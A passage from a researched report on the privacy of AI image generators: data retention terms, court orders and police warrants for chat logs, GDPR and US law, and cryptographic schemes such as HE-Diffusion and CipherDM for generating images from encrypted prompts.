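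Companies also send user material to outside organizations after checking it. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US body that collects reports of child abuse material. The totals do not separate uploaded pictures from generated ones or from text. A mistaken report could expose an innocent customer's picture to strangers.

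### A court order in a private lawsuit

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's output as possible evidence. On 13 May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", as quoted in the company's objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025). The order required OpenAI to keep deleted chats, which it had normally erased within 30 days.

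According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most developers who send requests to OpenAI's models from their own software. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores those customers' prompts or the answers.

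OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. In late October it was still holding some data from April to September because the Times continued to demand it. The company said that only a small legal and security team could open this data and that it was not giving it to anyone at that time. A customer who deleted an image prompt in June could not be sure it was gone by the autumn.

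Meanwhile the publishers asked for older conversations. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion, while The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) gives the original figure as 120 million. The two sides ended up disputing a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant to the case and offered to search for the relevant ones. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein later upheld Wang's decision and was not persuaded by OpenAI's privacy argument.

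The recipients are the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants, who are not allowed to publish what they read. OpenAI also said it would remove names, passwords and other identifying details before handing over the conversations. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that clues to people's identities remain after such removal, but their study used whole conversation histories. A random sample of single conversations will rarely contain many from the same person, which makes profiling much harder.

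ChatGPT was already generating images during part of the sampled period, so some of the 20 million conversations are probably image requests. The publishers had no interest in those, but the sample included them because OpenAI stored them with everything else.

Litigants can also ask for one person's data. OpenAI (2026) published instructions in April for serving it with civil subpoenas and similar requests. The company says it will notify users before disclosing anything, where the law allows, and will produce only what the law permits.

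### Police demands

The clearest image case is the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht over the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. When federal prosecutors charged him with arson that October, they quoted his July 2024 ChatGPT prompt for a picture of a burning forest, a fleeing crowd and rich people laughing behind a gigantic gate. OpenAI told Axios that it had answered "standard law enforcement requests" about the suspect (*Palisades arson suspect allegedly used ChatGPT to create images of burning city*, 2025).

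Much more came out at the trial in June 2026. *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the lead investigator had reviewed more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's interactions with ChatGPT, including requests for dozens of images about wealth and environmental destruction, and described the chats as a kind of diary. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026), jurors also heard that the defendant swore at ChatGPT when it told him that a scene was too violent, which shows that a request can survive as evidence even when the service objects to it.

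Particle.news' *Jury Selection Begins in Federal Trial Accusing Jonathan Rinderknecht* (2026) reports that the judge excluded the AI-generated images before the trial began, although the investigator later described them. She told jurors to treat the ChatGPT records as evidence of possible motive, state of mind or intent, and not as evidence that Rinderknecht had lit the fire. That trial ended without a verdict. LAist's *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* (2026) reports that a second jury convicted him in November. Outsiders can't know whether the image prompts influenced the jurors. It is also unclear how many of the records came from OpenAI, because investigators had seized his devices and obtained more than 40 warrants.

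The first known federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data became public in October 2025. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the unidentified administrator of several child abuse sites mentioned using ChatGPT to an undercover agent and shared some prompts and replies. The government then asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the person who had typed the prompts, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet.

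Pfefferkorn considers that warrant properly limited, since the prompts and long replies were distinctive enough to point to one account, but she worries about broader ones. US police have already asked Google for everyone who searched for a certain phrase, and they could use a similar warrant to ask OpenAI for everyone who typed a certain prompt. OpenAI's policy at the time required requests to clearly identify the accounts, but Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that many people typed. Police who find an offensive political cartoon with OpenAI's watermark might also ask which account made it.

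Government requests for user data are growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024. By its own reports, it received 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Only some of these requests are for content, meaning what users wrote or made. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in response to 62, covering 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of ChatGPT's approximately 800 million weekly users at the time. Requests for content nearly doubled to 146 in the following six months.

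### What would deleting the data have prevented?

If every operator had erased the prompt, the uploads, the picture and the seed as soon as the user had the result, the open databases would have held almost nothing of interest. The break-ins would still have exposed email addresses. Have I Been Pwned hides the Muah.AI and My Lovely AI lists from public search because just appearing on one could harm somebody. Users would also have lost the ability to return to their old pictures, which apps like MagicEdit offer.

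The Times case is the best evidence that the timing of deletion matters. The court's order suspended OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days, but it did not affect zero data retention, which left nothing to preserve. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much.

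Police would also have found fewer old prompts. Pfefferkorn notes that Google stopped storing Android users' location history after police requests for it multiplied. In the Palisades investigation, agents could not get phone-location records from Verizon because it keeps them for only a limited time. The defence lawyer argued that the missing records might have shown other people near the fire, so deleting data can hurt a suspect as well as protect one.

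Police could still obtain a good deal of information if companies deleted prompts and images. Of the 794 government requests in early 2026, 620 were for account information rather than content, and a company that bills its customers has to keep some of it. Investigators can also find prompts and pictures on a seized phone. In the child abuse case, the suspect himself gave the prompts to an undercover agent.

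Almost no retention rule would have prevented the problem with the Meta AI feed, because users published the posts themselves, knowingly or not, and a feed has to store what it shows. A clearer publish button or no feed at all would have helped more. Immediate deletion would stop employees from browsing old pictures, but a company that wants a person to check suspicious requests has to keep them until someone has done so.

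Deletion does not protect a picture while the service is making it, because an intruder or employee with access to the running machine can read it then.

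## What do service terms and the law limit?

The length of time an operator keeps an image on its servers, and who may look at it, depend on the terms the user accepted and the law where the user lives. Terms vary widely between services, and much of the variation is in settings and exceptions that few people read.

Suppose the woman with the hospital portrait could have made it with any of five services. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers personal ChatGPT accounts, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini. Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025) dates from June of that year. Adobe (2025) published a security fact sheet on the business version of Firefly, its image generator. The *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, cover the Grok app and website, but Grok inside X has its own terms.

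| | ChatGPT, personal | Gemini app | Midjourney | Firefly, business | Grok app and website |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How long the service keeps prompts, uploads and pictures** | Until the user deletes them | 18 months unless the user picks another period | No fixed period | History until the user deletes it; generation logs for 90 days | Until the user deletes them |
| **After deletion** | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that reviewers have read stay for up to 3 years | Up to 30 days after the user closes the account | Separate logs run their own course | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
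| **Training** | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Use "to improve" the service; no training switch listed | No, apart from optional feedback programmes | Logged-in users choose |
| **Human review** | Yes, for safety | Yes, including contractors | Not specified | Yes, to prevent abuse | Yes, including for product improvement |
| **Who sees pictures by default** | The user | The user | Everybody | The user, in company storage | The user |
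| **Private mode** | Temporary chat, up to 30 days | Temporary chat, 72 hours | Stealth Mode, on dearer plans only | None listed | Private Chat, up to 30 days |
| **Zero-retention contract** | No | None listed | None listed | None listed | Business customers only |

One company can also have different rules for different products. Google stores prompts, uploads and finished pictures in Flow, its tool for making images and videos, until the user deletes them, with no 18-month limit (Google, 2026).

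### What survives deletion

If the woman deletes her portrait from ChatGPT, OpenAI promises to remove it within 30 days. It makes exceptions for banned content and accounts, security, and legal duties such as a subpoena. If she had allowed training, it also keeps material already separated from her account. These exceptions have no fixed end date. ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*, an entry in a database of service terms, records nearly the same promise and similar exceptions in xAI's privacy policy of May 2026. The entry lists this type of clause on 275 of 352 platforms.

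Google's main exception is for human reviewers, some of them contractors, who read a subset of Gemini chats to improve the service. Google disconnects each chat from the user's account before a contractor gets it, and keeps the chat for up to three years even if the user deletes everything. Removing the account link gives reasonable protection to someone who asked for a picture of a robot, but much less to the woman in the hospital bed, because Google treats an uploaded photo like any other part of a prompt, and her face identifies her without an account name.

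She can avoid this by turning off "Keep activity" before uploading anything. Google then keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, though human reviewers may still look at them for safety. Turning it off is free, but she loses the saved chat history and some connected services, such as Google Workspace.

Feedback buttons can undo these choices, which users probably don't expect. If a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off rates an answer, Google collects up to 24 hours of her recent chats, including uploads, and can keep them for three years. xAI (2025) warned Grok users that it might train on their feedback even if they had opted out of training. Adobe stores rated images separately, with the user's identity, for six months.

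Firefly's business version has the most detailed rules, and under them one request can create several copies. Adobe saves the prompt, settings, uploaded reference and result in the user's history. When a user uploads a picture for the model to imitate its style, Adobe also logs a thumbnail, the prompt and the user's identity. For customers who buy protection against copyright claims, Adobe keeps a full-resolution copy of certain downloaded pictures, with the user's identity and the time, for as long as the contract lasts. Deleting the history may not remove that copy.

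Firefly users can also choose models from other companies. According to Adobe's (2026) fact sheet on these partner models, Adobe sends the prompt and reference images to the outside company, which may store them under its own terms.

Grok's terms give the company unusually broad rights. Users grant SpaceXSI a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use what they submit for any purpose, including showing it in public forums. The licence covers faces and voices, and users must vouch that everyone pictured has agreed. The company also promises to delete content on request, but the terms do not explain how this fits with an irrevocable licence. People who use Grok without logging in may have no choice about training, so they may have to identify themselves through an account to get one. The xAI FAQ of 2025 exempted users in the EU and UK from this.

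### Paying for privacy at Midjourney

Midjourney is the only one of the five that publishes pictures unless the user pays more. According to ConductAtlas, other users may see both the picture and the prompt unless the subscriber upgrades and turns on Stealth Mode. DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from the web, says Stealth Mode requires a Pro or Mega plan. Turning it on does not hide earlier pictures, which the user has to make private separately.

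Stealth Mode is also more limited than its name suggests. According to Terms.Law, which publishes automated readings of service terms, Midjourney offers it only on a best-efforts basis, and it covers publication on Midjourney's own website. Terms.Law also reports that Midjourney's licence over users' content continues after they close their accounts. Midjourney can still see pictures hidden from other customers, and its privacy policy sets no number of days for keeping them.

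### Zero-retention contracts

Businesses can get stronger terms than individuals. Many use OpenAI's models through its API, an interface that lets a developer's software send requests directly. OpenAI does not train on these requests unless the customer agrees, but it normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs can include prompts, responses and the results of automated checks.

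Under a "zero data retention" contract, OpenAI leaves the customer's content out of those logs. It has to approve each customer first. Its current image models qualify, including both versions of GPT Image 2.5, but the contract has limits:

- If an automated check flags an uploaded image as possible child abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, whatever the contract.
- Some features, such as stored conversations and uploaded files, keep data until somebody deletes it.
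- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after giving written notice. In some of these cases it may let staff read content that its classifiers flag.

This contract also protects the woman only partly if she uses a small portrait app built on OpenAI's models. The contract is between OpenAI and the app's developer, who may keep her photo for years. A newer version requires the developer to store content, either itself or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the developer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced "Private Safety Processing", in which automated systems look for patterns of misuse across many requests. OpenAI's staff receive only an alert with a category and severity.

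Personal ChatGPT accounts do not qualify for any of this, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes. ChatGPT Pro subscribers get the ordinary consumer terms.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all five services when they handle the personal data of people in the EU. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and its storage limitation principle allows the company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a number of days, so a company can often justify keeping data longer by naming another purpose.

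Gemini still works when "Keep activity" is off and chats are stored for only 72 hours, so Google cannot easily argue that it needs to keep them for 18 months to generate an image. It can argue that users want their history and that it needs chats to improve its models. A regulator might accept 18 months of storage for user history but much less for model improvement.

The regulation also requires data protection by design and by default, which means building the limits into the product and making the initial settings protective. Under Article 25, a company's default settings must not expose personal data to an indefinite number of people unless the individual takes action to allow it. Midjourney's public gallery seems hard to reconcile with this when a picture shows a real person or a prompt appears beside a username that identifies somebody. Midjourney could answer that sharing is central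 to its service, and a prompt for a castle at sunset may contain no personal data. But under the rule as written, a user should not have to buy a more expensive plan to keep a family photo private.

Companies also need a legal basis for each use of personal data. To generate an image, OpenAI and Google rely on their contract with the user. For training, they rely on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to process data without consent if its interest is real and the person's rights do not outweigh it. The user can object to training, and both companies provide a setting for this.

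A company's legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

The EU's Court of Justice has read this rule broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, known as *OT*, an ethics commission wanted to publish officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. Readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and the court held that this was enough to make the data sensitive. A 2023 judgment against Meta added that the rule applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though a customer might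 be buying them for someone else.

None of these cases concerned image prompts, but the last one resembles the hospital portrait. The woman might be making a get-well card for her sister, just as a pharmacy customer might be collecting her sister's tablets. If the court applied the same reasoning, OpenAI or Google would need an Article 9 exception, probably her explicit consent, before training on that request. Article 9 could also cover Llama 3.3's wrong guesses about Zaman and Garimella's volunteers when they concern religion or politics, because the guesses do not have to be correct.

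Almost any large collection of prompts reveals something sensitive about someone, so a strict reading of the law would require explicit consent for nearly all training on users' requests. No regulator could easily check every log, and the companies have chosen to warn users instead. Adobe (2026) tells users not to enter health records or precise locations in features that it did not design for such data, and Google asks people to leave out anything they would not want a reviewer to see. These warnings do not count as consent or release the companies from their own duties.

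The GDPR also lets people request a copy of their data and demand its deletion, although a company may refuse deletion if it needs the data for a legal claim. A friend shown in an uploaded photo has the same rights, but would have to know that the photo exists to use them.

The EU's AI Act adds few rules on storage. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary image generator is not high-risk, so its operator cannot cite the Act as a reason to store everybody's prompts. From August 2026, under its original timetable, the Act requires companies to mark AI-made images in a form that software can detect.

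A company can mark a picture as AI-generated without revealing the prompt. Adobe automatically attaches a signed record called Content Credentials to Firefly pictures, which lists the tool and the kinds of edits but never the prompt. A mark could still help someone trace a picture if it contains an identifier that the company can match to an account. California's AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026, requires large providers to embed a unique identifier, the time and the name of the system.

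### American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so rights depend on the state. Californians can ask a company that meets the state's size thresholds what data it holds about them, have that data deleted, and stop the company from selling it or sharing it for advertising. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. In the statement required by this law, Midjourney answers "yes" to both collecting and disclosing inferences about preferences, psychological trends, attitudes and intelligence. These are the law's broad categories, so the answer doesn't prove that Midjourney builds psychological profiles, but the company has not ruled it out.

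California also requires companies to tell people how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they decide. Midjourney's stated retention period, "as long as is necessary", meets that requirement weakly at best. Maryland is stricter than most states and allows companies to collect sensitive data only when it is strictly necessary to provide a service the customer requested.

An unusual Illinois law requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of somebody's facial geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how careless the company was. The law does not cover ordinary photos, but it can cover a numerical template made from one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action under this law over its photo-tagging feature. An image service that turns uploaded selfies into reusable templates, for example to keep a character's face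 the same across pictures, could also fall under the law. Midjourney states that it does not collect biometric information.

The main federal authority is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false privacy promises. The clearest precedent for images is its case against Everalbum, whose photo-storage app told users it would delete their pictures when they deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept the pictures indefinitely and used some customers' photos to develop face recognition. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had trained with them.

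CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies as part of an inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. The demand does not show that either company has broken its privacy policy, but the agency could compare the companies' promises with internal records that customers never see.

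### Proposals for stronger rules

Mozilla asked Meta for something close to privacy by default after the Discover feed exposed people's chats, and European law arguably requires it already. The argument against it is that a public gallery helps beginners learn to write prompts, and Midjourney describes fostering social connection as part of its purpose. A service could keep the gallery but ask before adding each picture. The gallery would have fewer pictures, a minor loss compared with exposing somebody's medical portrait.

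Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about short retention. Anthropic now keeps business customers' data for 30 days on its most capable Claude models. Axios quotes the company as saying this is essential for catching sophisticated attacks spread over several requests, even though customers will dislike it and it could hurt the company's business. OpenAI agrees that looking at requests one at a time can miss a pattern, but it hopes to find such patterns without its staff seeing the content.

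Both companies were thinking mainly of text models and risks such as hacking. Their argument also applies to some extent to images, because Fontana and colleagues found that people often undressed the person in a photo through a series of small edits. But those edits were usually made in one conversation, so checking the whole conversation before deleting it would catch many of them without a 30-day archive.

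King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University analysed the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to use customers' chats to train and improve their models. Only some let users opt out. OpenAI does, and it argues that training on users' content improves its models for everyone. A rule requiring users' consent before training would give companies less data, and the people who opted in might not be typical.

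Adobe's terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, rule out training generative models on users' content, except for pictures they submit to Adobe's stock-photo marketplace. This suggests that an image company can develop generative models without training on its customers' other files. However, the marketplace gives Adobe a supply of training pictures that a newer company would lack, so the same rule would be harder for smaller competitors to follow.

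**Legal privilege.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that conversations with an AI should have protection similar to that given to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Privilege would stop courts from using many of these records as evidence. Critics object that doctors and lawyers have professional duties to their patients and clients that chatbots lack, and that privilege would help AI companies withhold evidence in lawsuits against them.

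Current law does little to protect users. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York fraud case, Judge Jed Rakoff held in February 2026 that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose user data to others, including the authorities. A company's broad terms can therefore weaken a user's position in court as well as her privacy. For images, someone who illustrates an injury to explain it to a lawyer would probably have a stronger claim to privilege than someone who asks for a picture of a burning city, but privilege would not prevent staff access or break-ins.

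### Can users rely on a promise?

The main objection to these protections is that a company can change its promises, a court can override them, and users cannot check whether the company keeps them. Recent events support all three points.

Several of Anthropic's business customers had zero-retention agreements, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), but the company still introduced its 30-day rule. A court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. A service's owner can also change. SpaceX became the parent company of Grok's maker in February 2026, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. OpenAI's and Midjourney's policies allow them to pass personal data to a buyer.

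The Grok case shows why a provider's promises about data are hard to check. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from the same company, was uploading customers' entire codebases. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk promised to delete everything, and the company said it never kept data from customers with zero-retention contracts. The researcher could detect the uploads because the data left the customer's computer, but deletion happens on the company's servers, and Axios reported that it was unclear how customers could verify it.

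Those who defend relying on companies' promises reply that breaking one carries penalties. Under the GDPR, a company that violates the regulation's basic principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The FTC warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training on existing data could be unfair or deceptive. Customers can also punish a company by leaving. Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) reports that Adobe wrote its no-training pledge into its terms within days of an uproar over a different change to them.

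These penalties are uneven. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and Everalbum paid nothing. But the agency can seek large sums once a company breaks an earlier settlement, as Facebook did before it agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, also makes it harder for users to sue. Its terms send disputes to courts in two Texas counties, waive class actions where the law permits, and exclude liability for hacking unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Europeans have separate terms.

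Independent auditors can inspect servers and deletion logs that customers can't, but they can still miss a great deal. The accounting firm PwC, which assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the FTC, concluded that the programme's controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data. An audit of a system in March also can't rule out that an engineer will turn on a new log in April.

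Penalties are probably enough to stop a large company from lying about retention, since it has many employees who could report it and a lot of money to lose. They do less to limit broad exceptions, because a company that keeps a flagged picture for three years under its published terms has not broken a promise. They matter least at small services such as GenNomis, which can disappear after a leak.

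## Can the server generate an image from an encrypted prompt?

Even if a service deletes a picture immediately, the picture is exposed while the service is making it, because the model normally needs unencrypted data. Two cryptographic methods avoid this. With homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. With secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they compute the answer together.

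Both methods can produce the correct output without revealing the prompt to anyone. But the published image systems either take far too long to generate an ordinary picture or save time by leaving revealing data unencrypted.

### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Secret sharing, the usual basis of multi-party computation, is the easier method to understand. Suppose a user wants three servers, A, B and C, to calculate with the number 7 without learning it. All arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 207 counts as 7. Her phone picks 58 and 93 at random, then chooses 56 to bring the total to 207. Server A receives 58 and 93, B receives 93 and 56, and C receives 56 and 58.

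Each server lacks one share, which could be any number from 0 to 99. The secret could therefore also be any of those numbers, so the server learns nothing about it. Two servers that combine their shares have all three and can recover the 7. Real systems use the same method with much longer numbers, often 64 bits.

The phone then shares a second number, 5, as 21, 40 and 44.

| | Share 1 (held by A and C) | Share 2 (held by A and B) | Share 3 (held by B and C) | Total, last two digits |
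|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 58 | 93 | 56 | 7 |
| Second secret | 21 | 40 | 44 | 5 |
| Sum | 79 | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Product, before masking | 91 | 52 | 92 | 35 |
| Random masks | 17 | 60 | 23 | 0 |
| Product, after masking | 8 | 12 | 15 | 35 |

To add the secrets, each server adds the shares it already holds. The servers exchange no messages, and the new shares total 12.

Multiplication takes more work. Multiplying each share of one number by each share of the other gives nine products, and each server can calculate three of them. Server A calculates 58 × 21 + 93 × 21 + 58 × 40 = 5,491 and keeps the last two digits, 91. B gets 52 and C gets 92. The three results add up to 235, and the last two digits, 35, are the correct answer.

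But each server now holds only one share of the product and needs two to continue, so it has to send its result to a neighbour. The servers first add random masks that total zero, because the unmasked results could reveal something about the shares that the neighbours lack. Unlike addition, multiplying hidden numbers requires messages between servers, so running a large neural network creates a great deal of traffic.

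Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. In a toy version, the user's secret key is 1,001, and she encrypts a number by adding a random multiple of the key. So 7 becomes 34 × 1,001 + 7 = 34,041, and 5 becomes 52,057. The server adds these to get 86,098. The user divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 12. If the server multiplies them instead, it gets 1,772,072,337, and the remainder is 35.

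The toy breaks down if the hidden result grows past 1,001, because the remainder is then wrong. It is also easy to crack. Real schemes mix a small random error into every encrypted number for security. This creates a similar limit, because the error grows with each operation, fastest with multiplication, and eventually makes the result unreadable. The server can refresh the encrypted number before that happens, a step called bootstrapping, but this is slow. Chen and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation overall as ordinary computing.

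### Why softmax costs so much

An image model consists mostly of huge matrix multiplications, which both methods can handle. Between them sit smaller functions that are not made of additions and multiplications. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares of attention:

$$\text{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Stable Diffusion uses softmax to decide how strongly each word of the prompt influences each part of the picture. If three words score 5, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the words get 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7% of the attention.

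A server working on encrypted scores cannot directly calculate an exponential or divide. Even checking whether a number is negative is hard, because a server that holds the shares 58 and 93 cannot tell whether the secret is large or small. The servers have to work this out together by exchanging several rounds of messages.

Engineers usually replace these functions with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such methods, lists some crude replacements, including $(x+c)^2$ for the exponential. With $c = 1$, the three words in the example would get 88%, 10% and 2% of the attention, so the second word would get more than five times as much as it should. Developers who use crude replacements retrain the model to make up for the errors. A more accurate polynomial avoids retraining but needs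 more multiplications.

The survey describes one multi-party system in which the non-linear functions took more than 85% of the running time, and one homomorphic system in which they took about 60%. Both systems ran transformers, the type of network in FLUX.2. In ordinary computing, the matrix multiplications take most of the time instead.

### HE-Diffusion and its shortcut

Chen and colleagues built HE-Diffusion in 2024 and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first estimated how long image generation would take with everything encrypted. Multiplying two test matrices took 0.12 seconds unencrypted on an ordinary processor and about 67 seconds encrypted on a graphics processor. The denoising network took 881 seconds unencrypted on the ordinary processor, so at the same ratio it would take 5.7 days encrypted.

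The paper labels this as the time for the model's forward pass. But it also gives 8.8 seconds for a single pass on the same type of processor, so 881 seconds is about a hundred passes and the 5.7 days appears to cover a complete run. The default settings also process three latents at once, which would reduce the time per picture, though it would still be more than a day.

To avoid this cost, HE-Diffusion encrypts only the small calculation at the end of each denoising step, and the system works like this:

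1. The user's device turns the prompt into an embedding with its own text encoder and sends the embedding unencrypted.
2. At each step, the device runs the first few layers of the denoising network on the current latent and sends the output, also unencrypted.
3. The server runs the other layers and obtains the predicted noise.
4. The server uses that prediction to update an encrypted copy of the latent, then returns the copy for the device to decrypt.

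A simple version of step 4 took 354 seconds. Chen and colleagues rearranged the formula so that only one multiplication and one addition involve encrypted numbers, which cut the time to 1.67 seconds. They then left the least important numbers in the latent unencrypted and packed the others together efficiently, which reduced it to 0.70 seconds.

This is the source of the paper's 500-fold speed-up, which compares two ways of encrypting the update and does not cover encrypting the network. A complete run took 106 seconds, compared with 35 seconds without encryption and 9.8 hours with the simple version. Chen and colleagues ran both user and server on one computer, and estimated that real communication would add about 3% to the time for the encrypted update.

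The pictures were nearly identical to those from the unencrypted model with the same random seed, scoring 0.9995 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 is a perfect match. This is unsurprising, because the network ran on ordinary numbers and needed no polynomial replacements.

### Does HE-Diffusion hide the picture?

With the known quantities gathered into two symbols, HE-Diffusion's update is

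$$x_{i+1} = a_i\,x_i + b_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the latent after $i$ steps. The multiplier $a_i$ comes from the model's published noise schedule, and $b_i$ combines the predicted noise $e_i$ with any fresh random noise. The server calculates both unencrypted. Chen and colleagues consider this safe because the predicted noise looks random and does not by itself reveal the latent.

The argument seems too optimistic. Chen and colleagues did not test the attacks described below, which are inferred from their algorithm.

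An operator that learns the complete latent at any step can calculate all the later ones and so obtain the finished picture. For example, if $a_i$ is 1.1, $b_i$ is −0.2 and one number in the latent is 0.5, that number must be 0.35 after the next step. The formula also works backwards, so the operator can calculate the earlier latents too.

Because the encryption is partial, the operator can read some of these numbers directly. In the paper's examples, about a tenth of each latent stayed unencrypted. Chen and colleagues checked that this tenth revealed little. Its similarity to the whole latent was only 2.8%, and decoding the unencrypted part of one example produced pure noise.

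But the paper compares the exposed part with the whole latent only one step at a time. In its design, the system would frequently choose which numbers to leave unencrypted during a run. Whenever a new position becomes readable, the server can carry its value forward to the last step. If the system independently chose a tenth of the positions 20 times, 88% of them would become readable at least once. Successive latents resemble each other, so the real share would be smaller, but the leak could still grow well beyond a tenth.

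Encrypting every number in the latent would not solve the problem, because the server also sees the predicted noise. The latent starts as almost pure noise, so the network's first prediction of that noise is almost a copy of the first latent. If the server uses this prediction in place of the hidden latent and runs the formula to the end, the result should be the finished latent minus the network's first estimate of the picture. That estimate is usually a blur, so what remains should be recognisable.

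Running the first few layers on the user's device probably does not help much either. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping those layers secret protected the input. But they assume the server knows the whole pre-trained model, so the layers are not secret unless the user changes them. An operator who knows these layers could search for a latent that produces the numbers the device sent.

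The server also has the embedding, from which it can generate similar pictures even without the user's text encoder. Chen and colleagues assume that the user keeps this encoder secret. They argue that known attacks for recovering the prompt's words need access to it, and that an embedding loses some of the prompt's information anyway. But the operator can see what a regenerated picture shows without knowing the exact wording.

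So HE-Diffusion probably would not hide the hospital portrait from an honest-but-curious operator that made some effort to recover it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not encrypt the network's forward pass and that users must therefore manage their embeddings carefully. Encrypting the update should be just as easy in FLUX-style models, because a rectified-flow step also just adds a known quantity to the latent, but the scheme would have the same weaknesses there.

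Wu and colleagues describe cryptographic approaches, including HE-Diffusion, as requiring orders of magnitude more computation than their own. That description fits the estimate for full encryption, since 5.7 days is about 14,000 times as long as 35 seconds, but not the partial scheme, which took three times as long as ordinary generation and protected much less.

Later work, such as *Private Sampling of Latent Diffusion Models for Encrypted Prompt* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025), focuses on protecting the prompt itself.

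### CipherDM and its three servers

*CipherDM* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) runs the whole denoising network using the kind of secret sharing shown above. The user's device converts its text or images into numbers and splits them among three servers. The model's owner splits the network's weights (its parameters) in the same way. The servers run every denoising step on shares and send back shares of the result, which the device combines into a picture. No single server sees the user's input, the picture or the weights.

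CipherDM replaces the computationally demanding functions with polynomials. For softmax, the servers first subtract the largest score from all the scores, so none is above zero. They ignore scores below −14, since $e^{-14}$ is too small for the system's number format to represent, and use a polynomial of degree seven between −14 and 0. For SiLU, a smooth function that diffusion networks use between their main calculations, they use four pieces: zero for very negative inputs, two polynomials in the middle, and the input itself above 6.

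The system can generate an image in under ten minutes, but the image in question is a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. A standard Stable Diffusion picture has more than 300 times as many pixels. The main times, all on a single processor thread, were:

| Test | Without protection | CipherDM |
|---|---|---|
| One digit, 50 denoising steps | 28 seconds | 534 seconds |
| One digit, 1,000 denoising steps | 373 seconds | 9,473 seconds |
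| Stable Diffusion's denoising network, 1 step | 44 seconds | 7,711 seconds |
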